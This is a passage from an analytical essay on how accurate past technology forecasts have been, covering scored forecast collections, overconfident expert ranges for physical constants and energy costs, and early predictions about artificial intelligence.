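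Raschka asked to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used to train each model. This is the most useful missing evidence, because the scaling law relates loss to computing power, not to date. If the 2026 models used vastly more computing power, the law may still hold, and the forecasters were wrong only about how much OpenAI would use. Otherwise, OpenAI has found much more efficient methods, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether those came from a new principle or from many small improvements.

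## Collections of past forecasts scored for accuracy

Some researchers have measured error rates by checking every forecast in an old list, or every usable forecast in a set of documents. Famous quotations cannot provide such a rate, nor can an industry chosen because its predicted limits kept failing. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions that Americans made during those years. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of new technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

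### How often the technologies arrived

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) assessed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight people with scientific backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45% met that standard.

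About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in all other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Of the four worst-rated forecasts, two were about human hibernation, one was about using nuclear explosives for mining and power, and one was about cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Only hibernation clearly seems to need an undiscovered principle. American and Soviet engineers did use nuclear explosions to dig craters and release natural gas, but radioactive contamination made the method unacceptable.

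In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar division in military technology. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a US Army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a fully tested system, a commercial product or a weapon in at least experimental use. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Technologies for gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

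Many of the original forecasts were only that a technology might exist if research went well. Kott and Perconti rewrote these as plain statements that it would exist, so their scores measure how often the technologies arrived, not whether the forecasters were overconfident.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, reported much lower success rates, from a project that covered 300 forecasts. Kott and Perconti give the rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Much of the gap between 14% and 0.76 probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the error in its date was within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For a 1996 forecast about 2020, which looks 24 years ahead, the technology would have to arrive between about 2013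 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to 435 verifiable forecasts from 16 reports that looked at least ten years ahead. Among the reports with more than 15 verified forecasts, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) had the lowest success rate, with 10 or 11 of 61 forecasts succeeding (Mullins's tables disagree). Gordon and Helmer surveyed 82 people for the research organisation RAND using the Delphi procedure, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panels expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, fusion power by about 1986, and some control of regional weather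 by about 1990.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) examines past predictions by Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it, and he chose these three because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. The firm Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones.

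| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

All three writers did better on predictions about technology alone than on those that included its effects on the economy or culture, which agrees with Wise's finding. Arb classed predictions as "difficult" if Arb judged that they went beyond the trend of the time or had no trend to go on. The three writers got 40% of these right, compared with 45% of the rest. The small gap might mean that forecasters do almost as well without a trend, but it might also reflect how Arb scored difficulty. Arb's label for the highest level was "prescient", and a scorer who knows that a prediction came true may be readier to call it that.

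Arb's scoring is also open to dispute. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that Arb had scored this as incorrect, although people were in space by 1961. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used an AI model to rescore one of Asimov's articles, and its scores were the same as Arb's for seven of ten matched predictions.

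The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. The blogger Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists and found much lower accuracy, including 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku.

### The direction of the errors

Most of these lists can show only that forecasters were too optimistic about whether a technology is feasible, not too pessimistic, because nearly every entry is a forecast that something will happen. Kott and Perconti's list includes forecasts that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, but such entries are rare. An expert who dismissed a technology altogether would usually have left it off the list.

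Wise compares the two kinds of error most directly and finds no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. This counts against the idea that forecasters are generally too pessimistic, although a forecaster can expect no change without thinking a technology impossible.

Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of mental health care in which forecasters predicted in 1981 that nine developments would happen and nine others would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

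When forecasts gave dates, Fye and colleagues found that events came early about as often as late. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts as a whole. But researchers can calculate the error in a forecast date only if the event has happened. Suppose forecasters expect five technologies to arrive in 2000, but one arrives in 1990, one arrives in 2010 and the other three never arrive. The average error for the two that arrived is zero, although the forecasters were too optimistic about four of the five.

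This matters most for the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample, all but one of which came from the RAND study. Nineteen of the predicted events had happened within 23 years of the forecast, on average about six years earlier than the experts expected. Most of the others had not happened at all. At first sight, the experts seem to have overestimated both how many of the technologies would arrive and how long those that did would take.

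But the six-year figure is weak evidence of pessimism. The average leaves out events that have not happened yet, so it misses the longest delays. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, later pointed out that Mullins also treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Mullins took some of the forecasts from the RAND report's short sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000. If a sketch correctly says that a technology will be in use in 1984, but people start using it in 1970, Mullins would record an error of 14 years. One forecast for 1984 was a light, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers, although soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942.

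The evidence of excessive optimism is stronger for Kahn and Wiener. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their 100 innovations. They described a second list of less likely innovations as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or chances of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given everything on the first list more than 83%. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. Even on a weaker reading that Muehlhauser considers, in which they meant chances of about 65–90%, they would have been overconfident.

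Other futurists made the same kind of error. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Karnofsky reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, but that those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right.

In *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier forum post, Muehlhauser suggests that the direction of the error depends on who is forecasting. His impression is that educated opinion nearly always greatly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility much better but expect it too soon. This would explain both the sceptics' famous mistakes and the many failed predictions by futurists. However, the scored collections contain little evidence about people who aren't futurists, because futurists publish most lists of future technologies.

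### Experts compared with other forecasters

Among these researchers, only Wise compared experts with non-experts directly. The study found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. If experts and non-experts are about equally likely to be right, an expert's confidence deserves no extra weight without other evidence to support it.

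Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's long-range sample, however, about two-thirds of the events forecast from numerical trends had happened, compared with about a third of those forecast by experts. Nearly all of those expert forecasts came from one ambitious RAND study in 1964, so the difference may reflect what RAND asked about more than how well experts judge.

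The expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, against an estimated 21% for a random guess, so the results do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than an uninformed guess. The statistical test found no convincing evidence that experts were worse than guessing, but that is not evidence that they were better. The 21% is probably too high, because it assumes that every event happens at some point in a 59-year period, and many of the events had not happened at all.

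### Muehlhauser's objections and what survives them

Muehlhauser reviewed such records for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. One reason is vague wording. The RAND study forecast a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The accuracy of that forecast depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. The study also predicted "reliable" weather forecasts without defining how accurate they would have to be.

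The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so most of the scored collections cannot be used to judge whether the forecasters were overconfident, however many forecasts the collections contain.

A third problem is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can score well by predicting only what everyone already expects. To judge how difficult the forecasts were, researchers would need a comparison, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple extension of past trends. Fye and Mullins compared the forecasts with random guesses, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing. He adds that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since hardly anybody planned to check their forecasts.

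Karnofsky accepts that many past forecasters were overconfident but thinks we can still learn from their records. He thinks people often get 40–50% of interesting long-range predictions right, but sometimes present them with too much confidence. Predictions that are right half the time can be very useful to a planner, provided they are not obvious and the planner does not treat them as near-certain. But there is no objective measure of how obvious a prediction was, so Karnofsky had to read the predictions and judge for himself. He also had a stake in the answer, because he was defending the value of forecasts about advanced AI.

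Comparisons within a single study are less vulnerable to these objections, because the same judges apply the same rules to all the forecasts. The clearest example is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright found this for predictions made in 1967, Kott and Perconti found a similar advantage for information technology in predictions from the 1990s, and Fye and colleagues found one for computers and robots. The three studies used different scoring rules. Forecasters may simply have made safer predictions about computers, but we would also expect this result if progress by grind is easier to forecast than progress by insight. None of the studies sorted its forecasts by whether the technology needed a new principle, so none tested this directly.

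### What the lists left out

Accuracy scores for past forecasts leave out the technologies that nobody forecast. Suppose a panel names 60 technologies and 45 of them arrive. Its success rate is 75%, but if 90 important technologies arrived during the period, the panel foresaw only half of them. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that their forecasters missed, and they call this a more profound limitation than the difficulties of scoring. Failing to think of a weapon may hurt an army as much as spending money on one that doesn't work.

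The RAND study shows how a procedure can encourage such omissions. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the researchers asked participants to name breakthroughs they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. This directs experts towards solutions to problems they already know about. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected", so they were not overconfident about the completeness of their lists.

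The 136 entries from the panels on science, automation, space and weapons include no personal computer, mobile telephone, microchip or medical body scanner. The economist John Kay finds the same gap in other futurology of the 1960s. Forecasters expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer, and did not foresee that computers would become small and cheap enough for people to own. Engineers achieved this mainly through decades of painstaking work, so undiscovered principles do not explain the omission well.

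It was possible to imagine such devices. In 1964, the year of the RAND report, Asimov predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* thought that failing to predict home computers, the web and antibiotics was worse than predicting too much. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. A third objected that writers produced so much science fiction that one could find a match for almost any invention. With so many stories, a planner in 1946 could not have known which to believe.

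The RAND panels listed some technologies that would need unknown principles or methods. They treated control of gravity as conceivable by 2100, which surprised Gordon and Helmer. They also expected people to be able to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes, with a median date of 2000, although nobody yet had the methods for cutting and joining DNA. In April 2000, doctors in Paris reported correcting a severe inherited immune deficiency in infants with gene therapy. The panels' date was very close, but one success among so many misses does not show that experts can make such forecasts reliably.

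The study also left many of its pessimistic judgements out of its final list. The weapons panel proposed 58 systems, and the researchers dropped 26 because most members thought the systems were very unlikely to be feasible in the foreseeable future, would not be effective, or both. Some of these judgements were close to verdicts of impossibility, and scoring only the final list does not show how many of them were wrong.

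In 1937, a US government committee led by the sociologist William Ogburn published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a report meant to anticipate new inventions and their social effects. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, it ran to 450,000 words. Later critics often complain that it missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and electronic computers.

Of these five, only nuclear energy depended on a principle still undiscovered in 1937, which was fission. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, and British researchers had detected an aircraft by radio in 1935. Turing had published the theory of a general-purpose computing machine in 1936, and Frank Whittle ran a jet engine in April 1937. The committee could hardly have known about all this work, some of which was secret. The examples show that a forecaster can miss a technology entirely even when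 somebody has already discovered what it needs. But critics chose them with hindsight, so they cannot be used to estimate what proportion of omissions come from unknown principles.

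## How often expert ranges contain the true value

When experts give ranges with a stated confidence, researchers can test for overconfidence by checking how often the ranges contain the true value. Scored collections of forecasts usually do not allow this test. Most of the ranges that researchers have scored are for quantities such as costs, not for whether a technology will work, but they still show whether experts make their ranges wide enough to reflect what they do not know.

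### Causes missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) used one in *Fault Trees* to test whether people notice what a list leaves out. Their tree sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

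Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those branches, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put 14%. A third group, whose tree lacked the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, put 23% there instead of 61%.

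Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they still increased the share for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. People also attributed more failures to a set of causes when Fischhoff and colleagues split its branch into two.

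This is the closest laboratory analogue of an unknown principle, because judging feasibility by elimination also depends on a list that may be incomplete. If experts behave like the mechanics, they will assign some probability to unlisted methods and obstacles, but too little. Describing the known methods in detail could worsen the error by leading experts to assign those methods even more probability.

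The experiment is an imperfect analogy for forecasting undiscovered principles. The mechanics had repaired many cars and could have remembered the missing causes, but nobody in 1933 could have remembered fission, so neglect of unknown principles might be greater than the experiment suggests. On the other hand, the experiment might overstate neglect, because participants could reasonably have assumed that the tree included the main causes, and some of the missing faults could have fitted under a remaining branch. The researchers could also calculate the right answer because they knew how much they had removed, whereas a forecaster does not know how much is missing, or whether anything is.

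### What expertise adds to a range

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found two reasons why people's 90% ranges usually contain the right answer only about half the time. The main reason was that people made their ranges systematically too narrow for the information they had, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. People were also inconsistent, making some ranges too wide and others too narrow, and they lost more correct answers from the narrow ranges than they gained from the wide ones.

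Narrowing a 90% range to 40% of its proper width is enough to produce the usual result. If errors follow a normal distribution, the range has to extend 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the best guess. At 40% of that width, it extends only 0.66 standard deviations on each side and contains the true value 49% of the time.

Overconfidence also depends on how the question is asked. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer, instead of giving a range of their own. An expert's probability that a technology will arrive by 2050 might therefore be better calibrated than the same expert's range of dates.

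In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested whether experts give better ranges in the subject they know. They asked 43 information-technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges on 20 questions about the technology industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert in one of the two subjects. They told everyone to expect the true value to fall outside about four of the 40 ranges.

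On questions with percentages as answers, experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On questions about quantities, the experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is because the industry questions involved enormous numbers, which the novices found hard to bracket.

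They then asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. These students expected the experts' ranges to contain the true value about 75% of the time and the novices' ranges 48%. Their prediction was nearly right for the novices but much too high for the experts. A planner who consults an expert can expect a better central estimate, but not necessarily a more reliable range.

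These participants answered factual questions that they didn't deal with at work, but other researchers have tested people on tasks closer to their jobs. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked statisticians, epidemiologists, clinicians and members of the public for 75% ranges on four outcomes, including infections and deaths in the United Kingdom. The table gives their results, as reported in CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*, and those of three earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review.

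| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and well-informed novices forecasting exchange rates a day or a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
| Professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management, on their own fields | 90% or 95% | typically 40–60% |
| Experts forecasting the Covid pandemic | 75% | 44% |
| Members of the public forecasting the Covid pandemic | 75% | 12% |
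| Auditors estimating account balances | 98% | 93% |

The Covid experts were much better calibrated than the public, so expertise can improve a range. They still substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would become. But all four outcomes came from one pandemic, so an expert who misjudged its growth would probably miss several of them together.

The auditors' hit rate came closest to their stated confidence. The experimenters had trained them in detail to express uncertainty and let them revise their answers, so it is unclear how much of their success came from their knowledge of accounts. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, conclude from a wider literature that experts judge well when their tasks are fairly predictable and rich in feedback. They also conclude that years of experience, specialism and the recommendation of peers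 are poor guides to who will judge well under uncertainty. Recruiting the most senior experts may therefore not produce better ranges.

### Error bars on physical constants

Physicists publish measured constants with a margin of error, and later measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986, reprinted 2012) compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones and found that the margins consistently understated the actual errors, much like the ranges people give in psychological experiments.

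Two values recommended by the physicist Raymond Birge differ from the modern values by several times their stated margins of error. In 1929, Birge began what Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes as a collective effort to combine the best available measurements of the physical constants. He gave the charge of the electron as 4.770 ± 0.005, in the units then in use. The modern value is 4.803, so the error was more than six times the stated margin. In 1941, he gave the speed of light as 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second. The value is now 299,792.458, so the error was about four times the stated margin.

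The error in the electron's charge came from a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air, not from an unknown principle. Birge had relied on Robert Millikan's experiments, which measured how fast charged oil drops fell and rose in air. Millikan used the wrong figure even though he understood how air slows a drop. Experts can therefore give ranges that are far too narrow even when they know the relevant laws.

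Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, explains that laboratories often estimated their margins of error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating a measurement reveals random error, but not an error that affects every repetition equally, such as one from using a wrong value for viscosity. Two laboratories could therefore each get consistent results and still disagree by far more than their margins of error.

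After later experiments failed to confirm many results, particle physicists began to require stronger evidence. They now usually claim a discovery only when a result lies at least five standard deviations from what known physics predicts. If the stated errors were exactly right, chance alone would produce an upward deviation that large about once in 3.5 million trials. The threshold makes sense partly because physicists do not fully trust the stated errors.

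Narrow margins of error are also useful in science. Grégis describes a disagreement over whether physicists should favour precision or safety, meaning margins wide enough to contain the true value. If two precise results conflict, physicists know that something is wrong and can look for it, whereas wide margins might hide the conflict. This argument works for constants because somebody will measure them again, but a government that bases its energy policy on one forecast may not get a chance to choose again.

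### Expert forecasts of energy costs

Energy technology provides a more direct test, because experts gave ranges for future costs and the outcomes are now known. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such ranges with the costs observed in 2019. They also made forecasts from various earlier years, using four models that extended past trends. The six technologies tested were nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen from water (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

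The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a well-calibrated set would contain the observed cost 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues then compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', even though the experts had been less accurate in the test against past costs.

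For five of the six technologies, both methods' central forecasts were higher than the actual costs. This is weak evidence of a general bias. If the six forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five would be too high 11% of the time (7/64). They were not independent, though, because the same climate policies and investors affected several of the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* gives similar warnings and says that the results do not show models to be better than experts in most cases.

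A separate test of wind forecasts found larger errors and less difference between methods. In 2015, researchers asked wind experts for low, middle and high forecasts of the cost of electricity from wind farms. The experts gave costs a 10% chance of falling below the low forecast. From 2014 to 2019, onshore costs fell by 28–36% and offshore costs by 28–49%, more than even the typical low forecast had implied. The researchers cautioned that five years is a short period for judging long-range forecasts.

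Extrapolating past trends would also have underestimated how quickly onshore wind costs fell. These costs had historically fallen by 10–20% each time the world's total capacity doubled, but between 2014 and 2019 they fell by 35–46% per doubling. Some studies had found offshore costs rising before 2014, so extrapolation would probably have predicted further increases, while the experts at least predicted that costs would start to fall. The more accurate forecasters in the survey tended to leave a wider gap between their low and middle forecasts.

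Experts may do better when they describe features of a technology that they can observe than when they forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to be customised. The researchers matched the answers to the rates at which the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%. Overlap is an easier test than the one for 90% ranges, which have a stated chance of missing the true value, and very wide ranges would always pass it.

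### How predictable cost trends are

A model's ranges can reflect its uncertainty accurately if they are based on the model's past errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a method for calculating such ranges and tested it on 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that the cost changes by a steady average percentage each year, plus a random shock that later years do not automatically reverse.

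In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster because a small error in the yearly rate adds up every year.

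Suppose a cost has fallen by about 10% a year over ten years, with yearly shocks of about 10%. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 35% of today's cost. The variance is 0.1² × (10 + 100/10) = 0.2, so the standard deviation is 0.45 on a log scale. A 90% range then runs from about 17% to 73% of today's cost. This range is still too narrow, because it assumes that the size of the shocks is known exactly and that yearly shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond's full method allows for correlated shocks.

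They tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only the data available then and comparing the forecasts with what happened. After they adjusted for how variable each technology was, the errors for different technologies and time spans followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate how large the surprises will be without knowing what will cause them. This supports the argument that people can forecast the rate of progress without forecasting what the advances will be.

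Extrapolating from past costs works only for technologies that already have a cost record. Nobody could have used this method for fission power in 1933, because there were no costs to plot. Technologies that never worked also have no cost record, so collections of cost histories mostly describe successes.

The models can also make similar errors. Wright's law, a common alternative to extrapolating a trend over time, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than a trend over time. When one method made a large error, the other usually made one of similar size in the same direction. Production of many technologies has grown at a fairly steady rate, which makes the two methods nearly equivalent, so their agreement adds little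 evidence that a forecast is right.

For newer technologies, it is also uncertain which model to use. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that forecasts for electrolysers can differ materially even at the same assumed learning rate, depending, for example, on whether experience with one design or in one region also makes others cheaper. A range that accounts only for uncertainty in the learning rate will be too narrow if the model itself may be wrong.

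### New principles, or learning and scale

The largest errors in energy forecasts were about solar power, and they did not come from an undiscovered principle. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* compares actual costs with the assumptions in models of the energy system. On average, the models assumed solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year in the 2010s, but they fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, those rates amount to falls of 23% and 80%.

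Engineers had been making practical silicon solar cells since 1954. RMI, an energy research organisation, estimates that the cost of solar panels fell by 24% for each doubling of production between 1975 and 2019. It attributes the fall to higher efficiency, new materials, better manufacturing and supply chains, and larger scale. Some of these improvements took research and good ideas, but none relied on a law or phenomenon that was unknown when the forecasters wrote.

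Wind power is similar. Turbines grew faster than the experts surveyed in 2015 had expected. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, typical turbine capacity had already grown by 44–48% of the amount the experts forecast for 2030. Governments also began awarding contracts by auction, which pushed prices down. Cheaper finance and steel contributed too, but for onshore wind they accounted for only a small part of the gap between forecasts and outcomes. Meng and colleagues likewise think that policies, markets and social forces probably caused the forecast errors in their study.

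So experts' ranges can be far too narrow even for incremental progress on known principles. This weakens the case that undiscovered principles explain overconfident feasibility forecasts, because the same overconfidence appears where no principle was missing. Undiscovered principles could still cause forecasts to miss, since ranges that are too narrow for technologies experts can already build and measure are unlikely to be wide enough for technologies that depend on a discovery.

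Social pressure might also have kept the forecasts close to the status quo. Ajay Gambhir, who studies the costs of low-carbon technology, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. This is one researcher's explanation, but it would apply equally to a scientist asked whether an unfamiliar technology is possible. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini found that the certainty experts express also varies by group. Energy experts in private companies generally gave narrower ranges than those in universities and the public sector, and Europeans gave narrower ranges than Americans.

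### Narrow ranges and pessimism

An expert whose range is too narrow can be both too pessimistic about early arrival and too optimistic about late arrival. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a technology will arrive between 2040 and 2060, but the range should have been two and a half times as wide, from 2025 to 2075. If the possible dates follow a normal distribution, the chance of arrival before 2040 is 26%, and so is the chance of arrival after 2060. The expert allowed only 5% for each. A critic who checked such forecasts in 2040 could find only the technologies that arrived earlier than expected, and might wrongly conclude that the experts are biased towards pessimism.

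Forecasts err in different directions for different technologies. Forecasters have usually been too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) says that many projections for both are still too pessimistic. But Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States that were too low by about a factor of three. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament also expected faster progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred.

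Forecast errors can also change direction for a single technology. After experts had underestimated how cheap offshore wind would become, its costs rose, and some projects in Britain and the United States failed to attract bids or were abandoned. Clean Air Task Force (2023) blames rigid reliance on particular forecasts. It also reports moderate cost increases for solar and onshore wind, and advises planners to consider cases where costs fall only a little or rise.

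Experts may underestimate progress in modular technologies, which factories make in large numbers, and overestimate it for large, complex projects. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the models predicted lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. Past errors on solar panels and nuclear plants fit this pattern, but the 2030 forecasts can't yet be checked against actual costs.

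*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) found that forecasters underestimated the cost of large construction projects in nine out of ten cases. The paper argues that honest mistakes would have been more evenly split between too high and too low, and suggests that promoters deliberately gave low figures to win approval. But forecasters who honestly overlooked obstacles could also have made one-sided errors, so the pattern alone does not prove deception.

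According to the paper, planners cannot foresee which geological, environmental or safety problem will make a particular project more expensive. But they can use past experience with other projects to estimate the risk that a problem of this kind will arise, and include that risk in the forecast. Technology forecasters could use base rates in the same way when deciding how wide to make a range.

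## Expert opinion on whether human-level AI needs a new principle

Since the 1950s, people who forecast human-level AI have disagreed about whether steady work on existing methods will produce it or whether it needs an idea that nobody has had. They have had no working example to study, whereas the energy experts who misjudged the price of solar panels knew that the panels worked.

### Early promises and denials

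In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and that a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*). In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists two broader predictions. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

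The methods needed to fulfil the chess prediction were already known when Simon and Newell made it. Claude Shannon had explained in 1950 how a computer could choose moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reached. Deep Blue did much the same at about 200 million positions a second, but the work took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had expected.

Simon's 1965 prediction depended on a method that researchers lacked. The AI programs he knew best followed rules that people had written. Computers later learned to handle language and images through neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells. The standard technique for training networks with several layers became widely known only in 1986, a year after Simon's deadline.

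The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that digital computers could never translate ordinary language well or recognize highly varied patterns, because people do these things with know-how that nobody can write down as rules. The mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council in 1973 that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and in a televised debate he called the general-purpose robot a mirage. George Pólya, a mathematician who studied problem solving, had made the narrower claim in *How to Solve It* (1945) that nobody would ever find unfailing rules for solving every kind of problem.

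| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | Failed on the date, came true in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be capable of any human work within twenty years | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967: researchers will substantially solve AI within a generation | Failed, if a generation is about thirty years |
| Dreyfus, 1972: digital computers cannot translate ordinary language well | Failed |
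| Dreyfus, 1972: hand-written rules will not produce such abilities | Not refuted, since researchers succeeded by another method |
| Dreyfus, 1972: intelligence requires a body | Looks wrong for translation and mathematics, untested for the full human range |
| Lighthill, 1973: AI had not delivered what its researchers promised | A fair judgement of the past, not a forecast |
| Lighthill, 1973: the general-purpose robot is a mirage | Not settled |
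| Pólya, 1945: no unfailing rules exist for all problems | Holds, and theorems of the 1930s support it |

AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, concluded that nobody could yet build Lighthill's robot, a machine that acts in the physical world at human level across a broad range of tasks. The report's contributors saw no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

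Dreyfus was largely right about the flaws of hand-written rules, the method most AI researchers were using, but he wrongly extended his criticism to every program a digital computer could run. Neural networks also run on digital computers, but nobody has to write their rules. Simon drew the opposite conclusion from Dreyfus, but he also underestimated neural networks.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

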